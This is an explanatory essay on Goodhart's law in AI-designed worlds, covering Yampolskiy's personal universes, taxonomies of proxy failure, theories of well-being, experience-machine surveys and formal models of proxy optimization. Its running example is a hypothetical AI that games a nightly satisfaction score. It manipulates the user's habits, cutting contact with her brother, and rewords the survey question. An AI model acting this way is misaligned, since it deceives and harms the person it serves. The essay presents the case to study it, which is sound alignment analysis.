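# Goodhart's Law and AI-Designed Worlds Built to Maximize Human Satisfaction

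## Designing a world for satisfaction, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once people or machines pursue the measure itself. It began as a remark about monetary policy. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want, took it up because most AI systems learn by increasing some number. The law would matter a good deal for a world-designing AI, which chooses the features of a virtual or physical environment where people will live. The AI's target is lives that are good for the people living them. No instrument measures that directly, so the AI has to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a satisfaction score or the hours people spend inside.

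### A world that changes every night

Suppose an AI runs a virtual world for a woman named Ruth, who lives there more or less permanently. At eleven each evening, a voice asks her to rate how good her day was from 0 to 10, and the AI's only instruction is to raise that score. It alters a few things while she sleeps, compares her next answers with the earlier ones, and keeps the changes that raised them.

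The AI can raise Ruth's score in many ways. The most obvious is to improve her surroundings, with more light in the kitchen or a view of the sea. It can also have her simulated neighbours call round more often and stop contradicting her, and make life easier, so that her bread always rises and her chess opponent blunders once a game. It can work on Ruth's own habits too. She scores about two points lower on evenings when she has written to her brother, who lives outside the simulation, so the AI adds a little more distraction after supper and she gradually writes to him less. It can even change how she is asked the question, by having a voice she is fond of ask about the nicest part of the day straight after a warm bath.

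Suppose her average rises from 6.5 to 9 over a year. The light in the kitchen probably did her good, but losing touch with her brother probably didn't, and the new wording didn't change her life at all. All three changes show up in the average in the same way, and the new wording took the least effort.

### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, advocates worlds of this kind in *Personal Universes* (2019). He splits the alignment problem into three jobs: learning each person's values, merging them into something acceptable to everyone, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks merging is the hardest. Centuries of moral philosophy suggest that nobody can combine people's preferences without sacrificing someone's interests, and he thinks the mathematics of voting suggests the same.

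Yampolskiy proposes giving each person an individual simulated universe instead of merging everyone's values. Each universe would be a virtual world realistic enough to pass for the physical one, and a superintelligent AI would keep adjusting it to suit its occupant. If Ruth wants church bells at six and her neighbour wants silence, both can have their way. The world need not be pleasant or fair, since some people want danger and competition. Yampolskiy would add an "undo button" for actions the occupant regrets. He also thinks it is probably desirable for occupants to forget that they are in a simulation. Two people could share a universe by agreeing on a joint set of values, though it would suit each of them less well, and they could later "divorce".

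The scheme removes conflicts like the one over the bells, but it does less to satisfy wishes about other real people. If Ruth wants her brother to forgive her, a simulated brother who forgives her would not satisfy that wish.

A larger difficulty is that Yampolskiy assumes some present or future method will learn each person's values accurately, which he notes frees him from worrying about wireheading (triggering the reward directly, without the activity that should earn it) and similar failures. His universes would follow each occupant's "Personal CEV", short for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what the person would want with better knowledge and clearer thinking. If the AI had this, there would be no gap between proxy and target, and Goodhart's law would not apply. Yet he also wants a metric for how satisfied people are with their universes, and concedes that such metrics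 are "notoriously hard to design and easy to abuse". He suggests collecting feedback from people inside the simulation, from the same people as they watch a recording of themselves, and from people who have tried other universes. This feedback is a proxy, like Ruth's nightly question, and its only protection is his assumption that the AI will not tamper with the person to improve the feedback.

A later paper, Ziesche and Yampolskiy's *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, comes closer still to her case. They worry that AI will take over the work and creative pursuits that give people their *ikigai*, a Japanese term for a reason to live, so they propose virtual replacements. An AI would start from a survey of the person's interests, recommend activities much as a dating app recommends partners, and refine the world by watching how the person behaves in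 it. To measure ikigai, they point to an existing questionnaire of nine statements, and they note that three of these depend on other people: having an impact on someone, contributing to someone or to society, and feeling needed. Simulated characters would supply that validation, in whatever amount the AI finds the person craves.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy distinguish this from wireheading because the person still has to carry out the activity. That difference is real, but it does not make the items about other people reliable. Ruth's agreement that someone needs her is good evidence only while it depends on whether someone does. Ziesche and Yampolskiy leave open whether simulated characters could be sentient. If they cannot, characters tuned to make Ruth feel needed will make her agree more strongly even though nobody needs her.

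### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, gave a paper on the United Kingdom's monetary management at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published it the following year. Central banks had begun to guide policy by the money supply, and each tended to pick whichever measure of money had the steadiest past relationship with incomes and inflation. Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". An account apparently by Goodhart himself, which a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a "humorous, throwaway line". According to the same account, the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could have upset any of these relationships, but the worst breakdowns affected the measures that governments had chosen as targets.

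The best-known version of the law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it omits his "tend to" and his mention of pressure, and both matter for Ruth. Ruth's score does not become worthless as soon as the AI adopts it. How far it goes wrong depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard the AI searches for options that score highly, and on how the score and her life diverge.

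Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four such ways. In the simplest, which they call *regressional*, the metric M equals the goal G plus some noise X, so selecting for a high M also selects for a high X. Ruth's answer reflects how good her day was, but also noise such as a headache or a joke she heard at five to eleven. Suppose that the true quality of the worlds the AI could build averages 5, that quality and noise are independent, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of the true quality of a world that scores 9 is then 5 + ½ × (9 − 5) = 7, so half of its apparent gain over the average is noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

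Regressional Goodhart is also the mildest of the four kinds. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, points out that a designer who faces only this problem should still pick the option with the highest score, because it remains the best bet even though it will fall short of its score. A reply to the post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, denies that the regressional kind is Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, since the relationship between score and goal does not break down.

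Noise does become dangerous when it is much larger for some actions than for others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth +10 each, and the agent's estimates of them err by about 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates err by about 100. The action that looks best is then one of the harmful ones about nine times in ten. For Ruth, the largest errors would be in the AI's estimates of strange changes it has never tried on anybody.

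In the *extremal* kind, pursuing the metric creates conditions in which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary people, those with fewer daily frustrations may well have both higher scores and better lives. The AI follows that pattern until Ruth has no frustrations left. Every loaf rises, every neighbour agrees, and she wins every game. Nobody in the AI's data lived like that. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways the relationship can fail. The pattern may have been too simple from the start, as when a straight line fits the middle of a curve, or a different process may take over past some threshold. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses the example of basketball, where height helps, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

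*Causal* failures come from the designer's own interventions. A good day improves Ruth's mood at bedtime, which raises her answer. Once the AI learns to set her mood directly, with a warm bath and some music every night, her answer reflects the bath and music instead of her day. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this case, the goal and the metric become independent of each other. Rewording the question is a cruder causal failure, which they call metric manipulation. In his post, Garrabrant said he could not think of a good AI example because most AI did not act in the kind of environment where the problem arises. A world-designing AI almost always acts in that kind of environment, since it controls the room, the company, much of the inhabitant's mood and the questionnaire.

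The *adversarial* kind requires someone else with their own aims. Suppose outside firms supply Ruth's companions and earn a fee for each appearance on a day that scores 8 or more. The firms learn to send their characters on her birthday and on the first warm day of spring. The characters' presence then predicts a high score, so the AI orders more of them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats the adversarial kind as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation, which fits, since that observation was about banks and governments. It may also be why Yampolskiy advises against letting simulated universes compete with one another for survival.

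This can happen without a malicious AI. According to Arbital, an agent that neutrally searches for very high scores will tend to find options whose scores overstate their true value, and a more capable agent searches more options. Researchers can use formal models of proxy failure to study when this does real harm and when it only wastes effort.

### Six readings of one evening

A nightly score is only one of the things an AI could try to raise. Ruth's evening offers at least six.

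After supper she plays cards at the village hall from seven until eleven. The system logs four hours and ninety hands. These figures measure engagement, the observed use of a product, which many social media companies have built their feeds to increase. At nine and again at ten, the AI asks whether she wants to play another round or go home and practise the cello. Both times she plays another round. These choices show her momentary preference, and they are more informative than the hours alone because she had an alternative.

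At eleven the voice asks how good her day was, and she answers 8. She enjoyed herself, and her answer reports that satisfaction. The voice then asks how she would like to spend her evenings, and she says she would like to play more cello and be in bed by ten. This stated preference contradicts both of the choices she has just made.

Suppose the AI then shows Ruth how she spent her evenings over the past month, asks what she would miss if the card games stopped, and gives her time to think. She ends up wanting cards twice a week, and admits that the cello was mostly her father's idea. Her new answer is a considered preference, which is a want that an actual person reports after some prompting to think about it. A considered preference need not be more high-minded than the first answer.

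Ruth's idealized preferences are what she would want with full information and a clear head. She would know that the AI deals the cards so that most games finish close, and that her brother has twice asked the operators whether she is well. She might then want to spend the evening writing to him. This idealized Ruth does not exist, so nobody can ask her what she wants. The AI has to model her, and the model is another proxy. Reflective endorsement depends instead on the judgment of the real Ruth. Her evenings would have it if she learned these facts, thought them over freely and still approved of how she spends her time.

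In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) draws a similar distinction among six things AI could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those their behaviour shows), informed preferences, interests or values. He argues that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from the choices people already make, because people could be mistaken. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies this point to clicks, which may neither benefit the person who clicks nor reflect their values. It adds that preferences can be adaptive, meaning that people have come to want less, or different things, to fit their limited options.

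*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that preferences should not be the target at all. It says people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of those deeper things. On that view, Ruth's card-playing and her remark about the cello are both evidence of what she cares about, but of different quality. This fits poorly with Yampolskiy's assumption that the problem of learning values is already solved. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that values and preferences are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit, and Ruth gave conflicting answers within a single evening. Any method for learning her values needs a way to determine which answer counts.

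### Three theories of a good life

The weight each reading deserves depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against his scheme but acknowledges that it has become standard.

According to mental state theories, well-being depends on how life feels from the inside. The best known is hedonism, which equates well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Many psychologists who measure happiness with self-reports and daily questionnaires seem to assume something similar, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry. For a hedonist, Ruth's score is a proxy for the right kind of thing. The warm bath is a real gain because she feels better after it, and only the reworded question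 raises her score without improving how she feels.

Desire theories equate well-being with getting what one wants. They became dominant through welfare economics, partly because economists can observe choices more easily than pleasures. These theories require the desired thing to actually happen, so if Ruth wants real people to need her, characters who make her feel needed don't satisfy that desire. Counting only a person's actual desires is a problem when the person knows little about the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan, trained as a monk since early childhood, who turns down life as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. Some theorists therefore count the desires a person would have if fully informed, which brings them close to idealized preferences.

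Objective list theorists hold that certain things benefit a person whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples, and some philosophers add autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Critics call the view élitist because it counts things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. One reply is a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. If friendship is on the list and that condition is left out, Ruth's letters to her brother belong in her life even though each one lowers her bedtime score by two points.

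## The case for building worlds around what people feel and choose

Ruth could fairly ask who decided that friendship belongs on the list. People who would build worlds around satisfaction or choice start from this complaint. If she would rather have a quiet evening than write to her brother, an AI that steers her towards writing to him is following someone else's idea of a good life.

### Who should judge a life

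Ruth knows how her evenings feel, which neighbours tire her and how much the cello still matters, and nobody else can observe most of this directly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when society interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. A world-designing AI would have far more data about Ruth than neighbours in Mill's time had about one another, which weakens his argument somewhat. But much of that data would be her own reports and choices, so the AI would still depend on her.

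A separate objection is to paternalism, which means overriding people's wishes for their own good. Even if the AI correctly predicted that Ruth would be better off writing to her brother, making her do it would treat a competent adult as a child. Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013) note in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy* that critics of "nudges", which steer decisions by changing how options appear, say they infringe on autonomy even though they are meant to help people decide better. The objection also applies to some ways of raising satisfaction, as when the AI added distractions after supper to raise Ruth's score without asking whether she wanted to write less. Anyone who takes this objection seriously has reason to put her choices ahead of her score when the two conflict.

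People can also measure satisfaction, which they can't do with idealized preferences. Ruth's operators can compare her satisfaction scores before and after a change, and an outsider can check their work.

Finally, every alternative requires someone to decide what is good for other people. Someone has to write the objective list, or settle which facts idealized preferences should include and how much reflection is enough. If that person undervalues solitude, they get it wrong for every solitary person in the world at once, whereas a mistake in Ruth's own report affects mainly Ruth. This is probably the best argument for the view, but its supporters don't avoid the problem entirely. Deciding to raise Ruth's bedtime score rather than follow her choices at the card table is also a decision about what is good for her, and supporters disagree about it.

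### Three objectives for one AI

A hedonist would have the AI track how pleasant or unpleasant each moment is for Ruth and maximize the total over the rest of her life. If h(t) is her pleasure minus her pain at time t, the objective is the integral of h(t) from now until her death. The AI could estimate h(t) by asking her at random moments during the day how she feels.

A life-satisfaction theorist would ask Ruth to judge her life as a whole by her own standards, perhaps once a year, and would maximize those judgments. Some theorists add conditions. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, for example, requires the judgment to be informed and autonomous.

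An actual-desire theorist would list the things Ruth wants and give each a weight w for how strongly she wants it and a value s, which is 1 if the thing really happens and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is the sum of w × s. Her choices and stated preferences are evidence for the weights, but the AI has to check what really happens in the world to determine s.

Suppose Ruth has always wanted to play a Bach suite in public. Practising bores her and she dreads the performance, but she would be proud of it for years. The hedonist's AI would weigh the boredom and dread against the pride, and might well cancel the recital. The life-satisfaction AI would keep the recital if remembering it raised her yearly judgment of her life, and would have little reason to spare her the boring practice. The desire-based AI would keep it because she wants it, even if it left her neither happier nor more satisfied.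 If she wants real listeners, the desire-based AI would also have to find some. The other two could use a simulated audience as long as she never found out.

Researchers disagree about these objectives, and some have changed their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped develop the moment-by-moment approach but later gave up on happiness as an objective, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *the unhappy quest for a happiness index*.

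### Satisfaction scores in research and policy

Large surveys in many countries already ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Economists use the answers as a stand-in for utility (how well an outcome serves someone's preferences) when they can't observe a relevant choice. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) lists several examples, including estimates of how much worse off people are when their neighbours earn more and how they trade off inflation against unemployment.

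Researchers can use the same data to price things nobody sells. Suppose a flood lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points, and an extra $10,000 of income raises it by 0.1. The flood does as much harm as losing $20,000. The British Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives a standard value of about £13,000 for raising one person's life satisfaction by one point out of ten for a year. If Ruth's nightly score counted as life satisfaction, her rise from 6.5 to 9 would be worth £32,500 a year, including any part of the rise that came from rewording the question.

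Using satisfaction as a stand-in for utility assumes that people choose whatever they think will satisfy them most. Benjamin, Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested that assumption.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

The survey covered 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. It used 13 scenarios, each with two options. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 and allowed about six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

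The two answers matched 83 percent of the time. Expected happiness also predicted choices better than anything else in the survey. Among the students, it explained 38 percent of the variation in choices, while eleven other aspects of life, such as health and social life, together explained 21 percent. All twelve together explained 41 percent. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to build worlds around satisfaction.

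The mismatches were systematic, though. In the Denver group, 12 percent expected the job with more sleep to make them happier but chose the money, and 1 percent did the reverse. In all seven scenarios that offered money, respondents favoured it more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Satisfaction data therefore understate how much people care about the $10,000, so the flood calculation would tend to come out too high. After expected happiness, the factors that best explained choices were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

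Agreement also depended on what was at stake. Among students who expected one option to make them happier, 95 percent chose that option when deciding between an apple and an orange, but only 62 percent did when deciding between following their interests and a more practical career. Almost all the rest expected to be happier following their interests but chose the practical career. An AI designing a world would make many decisions as important as the choice of a career, such as where Ruth lives and how she spends her days.

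When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any mismatches they might have made, only 7 percent said these were mistakes, and 23 percent expected to regret them. Many explained that they were giving up some happiness for their family or a long-term goal. Some psychologists would disagree and call the mismatches mistakes. If they are right, the AI should follow the happiness prediction.

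The study is limited because all the choices were hypothetical and respondents predicted their happiness without living through either option. Answering both questions may also have led people to exaggerate the contrast. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between choice and expected happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. The remaining gap means that an AI that raised only satisfaction would sometimes build a world that people would turn down.

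### The experience machine

Robert Nozick made a more extreme version of this point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe it was all real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which friendly aliens run the machines and everyone else can use one too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

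Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine, and most do. The philosopher Dan Weijers gave a version of the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 percent) preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). Many philosophers took reactions like these to refute hedonism, because if pleasure is all that matters, people would be better off in the machine. The best explanation for refusing seems to be that people care about living in contact with reality, and the best explanation for that may be that such contact is good for them. The argument also counts against life-satisfaction theories, since the machine could make people satisfied with their lives too. It is a weaker objection to desire theories, because people who want a real life would not get one in the machine.

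But some people refuse for reasons that ignore the terms of the story. In Weijers's survey, about a third of those who refused gave such reasons, for example that the machine might break down. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) tested whether philosophers' training protects them from this mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario in a similar way, compared with 39 percent of laypeople.

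### People who are already inside

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He told students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine because of a mix-up, and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 46 percent wanted to stay when he said nothing about their real life, and 87 percent did when their real life was in a maximum-security prison. Even among students told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half wanted to stay.

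De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) supports this explanation with a simpler experiment. Researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered them the chance to swap. Only about 10 percent swapped, though roughly half should have preferred the other gift. On this view, people refuse Nozick's machine largely because it would take them away from the life they know.

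De Brigard's numbers are rough because only 24 students answered each version, so a result of 50 percent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone the students have ever known. That is a better reason to stay than habit, and someone who turns down Monaco to keep her friends isn't obviously irrational.

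Weijers tried to remove the bias by inventing a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. He must now pick one for good. When students were asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring his family and friends, 55 percent chose the machine, compared with 16 percent in Nozick's original scenario. Using intermediate versions, Weijers attributed 16 points of the roughly 40-point difference to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to Boris's divided past.

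Boris's life in the machine is also far more enjoyable, however, and *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) argues that this difference decides the comparison. Someone can think reality is good for Boris and still think that much more pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 respondents chose reality. A strict hedonist should be indifferent. Rowland didn't offer "no difference" as an answer, although only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting that they would have chosen it. The bigger problem is that choosing reality in this version means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is 95 percent sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. Rowland's result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

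### Other people and other machines

Weijers later tested how far relationships explain the reluctance to enter. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), he offered 140 American online workers a permanent place in a machine that would simulate improved versions of the people they loved, and 42 percent thought accepting would be best for them. When he told another 101 people that their family and friends had all entered their own machines and would never be in contact again, acceptance rose to 68 percent.

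*There's No Place Like Home* (2019) concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. The surveys support part of this. Real life loses much of its appeal once the people in it are gone, but nearly a third of respondents still preferred real life without them to an enjoyable simulation of them. The paper's further comparisons, such as an empty but real world against simulated company, rely on the audience's intuitions, not on collected data.

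These figures raise a problem for Yampolskiy's individual universes. If Ruth's brother enters his own universe, Ruth and the rest of their family have less reason to stay outside. Each of them could choose sensibly given what the others had done, and they could still end up in separate simulations even if they all would have preferred to stay outside together. An AI that followed each person's choice could not detect this unless it also asked them about the arrangement as a whole.

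People may answer differently when the question is about everyone. The philosopher Inglis described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies pure pleasure, with no virtual world, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future to aim for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 5.3 percent said yes. This suggests that a purely hedonist AI would have little public support. It is weaker evidence about well-being, because answers to a question about the future of all sentient life probably also reflect people's moral views.

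### From survey answers to value

These surveys cannot settle what is good for people. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't necessarily making a mistake, and the same could be true of someone who doesn't care about reality. The surveys can still undermine an argument that relies on people's reactions. Nozick's critics only needed to show that most people's refusal has other plausible explanations, and they largely succeeded. They did not show that hedonism is true, and Weijers himself concludes that his fairest scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories based on mental states.

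The answers matter more directly to an actual-desire theorist, who doesn't need a majority. If 42 percent want the machine and 58 percent don't, the AI can give each group what it wants. But it is hard to find out what someone wants when acceptance ranges from 16 to 68 percent depending on the story.

Ruth's case is harder still because she already lives inside. If the AI asks whether she would like to leave, De Brigard's results suggest that she might well say no, even if she would have a good life outside. Her answer would be a real preference, and overriding it would be paternalism. But her answer would be poor evidence that she would have agreed to enter.

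## The case that maximizing any partial measure eventually does harm

Ruth's AI raised her average score from 6.5 to 9 in a year, and its instructions give it no reason to stop. The score is a partial measure because it leaves out things that may matter to her life, such as whether she is in touch with her brother. If the AI keeps raising the score, it might run out of ways to help her, or it might start to make her life worse. Several researchers have modeled this problem mathematically and found that harm is likely under fairly broad conditions, though some of those conditions are doubtful in a designed world.

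### What happens to the things nobody measures

The best-known model comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which compares the designers of AI systems to King Midas. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, an incomplete description of what he wanted, and starved when his food turned to gold.

In the model, a world is a list of features, each with a numerical level that can't fall below some minimum. The features are things a person cares about, so more of any one is better if the rest stay the same. Raising any feature uses up limited resources. The person can't list everything they care about, so they give the AI a proxy that counts only some of the features. The AI then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

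Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final world, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose the AI had settled on a world where a missing feature, say Ruth's contact with her brother, was still above its minimum. The AI could reduce that contact slightly and spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the AI could not have settled on that world. The AI would reduce the contact because it takes up resources, even if it had nothing against her brother.

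The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and videos. It has four features: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

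Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. If the AI takes attention equally from diversity and well-being, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four levels are 5. The AI continues because the proxy can still rise. It ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1. The proxy rises from 6 to 10 to 14.1, so the designers would see no sign of trouble in it.

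### A world with only happiness and beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth uses a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. His world has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and the world's true value is x + y. Resources allow only worlds where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, so each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before.

The best possible world splits the resources equally. Then 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10, so x and y are both 3.32 and the total is 6.64. Now suppose nobody can measure beauty, so the AI maximizes happiness alone and produces no beauty. Since 2⁰ = 1, that leaves 19 for happiness, so x and the total are both 4.25.

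The AI has made the world a good deal worse if it began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but slightly better if it began at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

Starting from (3, 3), the AI can use spare resources to raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings the total to 6.58. After that, more happiness means less beauty. When happiness reaches 4, beauty is down to 2 and the total is back to 6. Raising happiness by the last quarter of a unit uses up the remaining 2 units of beauty, so most of the damage comes at the end, when the AI is making its smallest gains. Starting from (2, 2), the total can rise from 4 to 6 before it drops to 4.25. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end would conclude that the AI had helped, and would miss how much better the world had been in between.

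### When the loss outweighs the gain

The theorem about missing features does not by itself show that the final world is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it "may not even be suboptimal", for instance if the missing features matter very little. They therefore add a condition called compactness, which roughly requires that changing the world far enough in any one direction will either exhaust the available resources or make the world worse than whatever standard you have set. Diminishing returns tend to satisfy this condition, because each extra unit of a feature adds less value or takes more resources than the last. Given compactness, they prove that maximizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided some missing feature can fall low enough.

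Neth describes a case where compactness fails and the proxy does no harm. Two features take the same resources to produce, but one is always worth twice as much as the other. An AI that maximizes only the more valuable feature will also maximize true value, because every trade it makes of the other feature for this one increases true value.

He has two objections to compactness as an account of when proxies fail. The first is that the argument relies too much on the proviso about low levels. The world of happiness and beauty satisfies compactness, yet an AI that starts from (2, 2) improves it, because beauty can't fall below 0. The second is that compactness rules out any scale of value with a worst possible score. If we squeezed x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how worlds rank, the AI would make exactly the same mistakes, but compactness would no longer hold. A condition that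 depends on the choice of scale probably misses the real cause of the failure.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible world, at least one missing feature is above its lowest level. If that holds, an AI that maximizes the proxy can't reach a best possible world. *Actual Balance*, which is stricter, requires that some missing feature is above its lowest level today, and that every possible world where that feature is at its lowest is worse than today's. If that holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the AI had done nothing. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance.

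These conditions also assume less about value. Actual Balance requires only that we can rank worlds as better or worse, so it can appeal to people who doubt that anyone could put a number on a good life. Neth defends it with Chesterton's fence, the advice not to tear down a fence until you know why someone built it. The present world is far from ideal, but it is reasonably well rounded, and an AI that can't measure everything important should be wary of changing it radically.

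He also distinguishes two measures of the loss. Compared with the best possible world, maximizing happiness loses 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, which is the most value worth giving up to find out what really matters and aim at that instead. Compared with the starting point, it loses 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3) and gains 0.25 if it starts at (2, 2).

### Time and attention in a virtual world

A virtual world removes many ordinary shortages. Simulating a view of the sea takes almost no resources, and Ruth can have one without taking it from her neighbour. But she has only about sixteen waking hours a day, and limited attention in each of them. If she spends an hour playing cards, she can't spend it playing the cello. Friendship, learning and practice all take time, so the model applies to them much better than it does to the light in her kitchen.

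A comment on Thomas and Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), a post on an AI alignment forum, objects that the model makes it impossible to improve everything at once. This is slightly too strong, since a world at (2, 2) has room to raise both features to 3. But the model excludes cases where more of one thing makes another easier to get. If Ruth sleeps an hour longer, she may be more alert and cheerful all day. An AI trying to raise her score would then protect her sleep even though the score doesn't measure it. Friendship probably works similarly for many people. Writing to her brother is different for Ruth, because it lowers her score by two points and takes up her evening.

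Minimal Balance seems easy to accept in her case, because it only requires that the best life available to her contain at least a little of something her score leaves out. The main people who could deny it are hedonists who think the score tracks pleasure perfectly and so leaves nothing out.

Actual Balance is more controversial. It requires that losing all of something the measure omits would make Ruth's life worse than it was at the start, however much else improved. The obvious candidate is real company. Yet in one of Weijers's surveys, 42 percent of people thought that living permanently among simulated versions of their loved ones would be best for them. The answer may also depend on a person's starting point, even among people who agree about what matters. Losing every real relationship could easily outweigh years of pleasant evenings if Ruth had close friends and good health when she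 entered. But if she was lonely and in constant pain, the same AI could leave her better off, as it does when she starts at (2, 2).

Harm is more likely in virtual worlds for two reasons. First, Neth notes that a lack of control can prevent a proxy from failing completely, because other forces keep the features it omits from reaching their minimum. A world-designing AI controls nearly everything around its inhabitants, so it faces fewer such forces. Second, some of the omitted features can get much worse. Ruth could lose her knowledge of the outside world, but she could also come to believe many false things about it, which may be worse than knowing nothing.

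### When the measure is the goal plus an error

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no randomness. Other researchers start from the regressional kind of Goodhart effect, where the measure is the goal plus an error. In the earlier example, where the goal and the error followed independent bell curves of equal spread, half of the apparent gain was real. That share stays the same however hard the AI searches, so optimization is inefficient but never harmful. If scores could go that high, a world that scored 13 would probably be worth 9. The share is still exactly half if the goal and the error are correlated, as long as they jointly follow bell curves with equal spread.

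The result changes when extreme errors are more common. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably about two metres tall, because extreme heights are so rare. If they have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. When errors are heavy-tailed, like fortunes, and the goal's true values are distributed like heights, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error in scoring a fairly ordinary world.

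In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyze several combinations. They call the effect weak if maximizing the measure further becomes useless, and strong if it becomes harmful. In their power-law cases, the tail is very heavy because doubling the size of an extreme value makes it rarer only by a fixed factor.

| Goal | Error | What happens as the AI selects higher scores |
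|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Very weak: the goal keeps rising, and the link between score and goal fades extremely slowly |
| Between fixed limits | Exponential | Weak: the goal rises, then levels off |
| Between fixed limits | Power law | Strong: the goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law, heavier tail than the error | Power law | Benign: the score is an excellent guide even at the very top |
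| Power law, lighter tail than the error | Power law | Strong: among the top options, higher scores go with worse outcomes |

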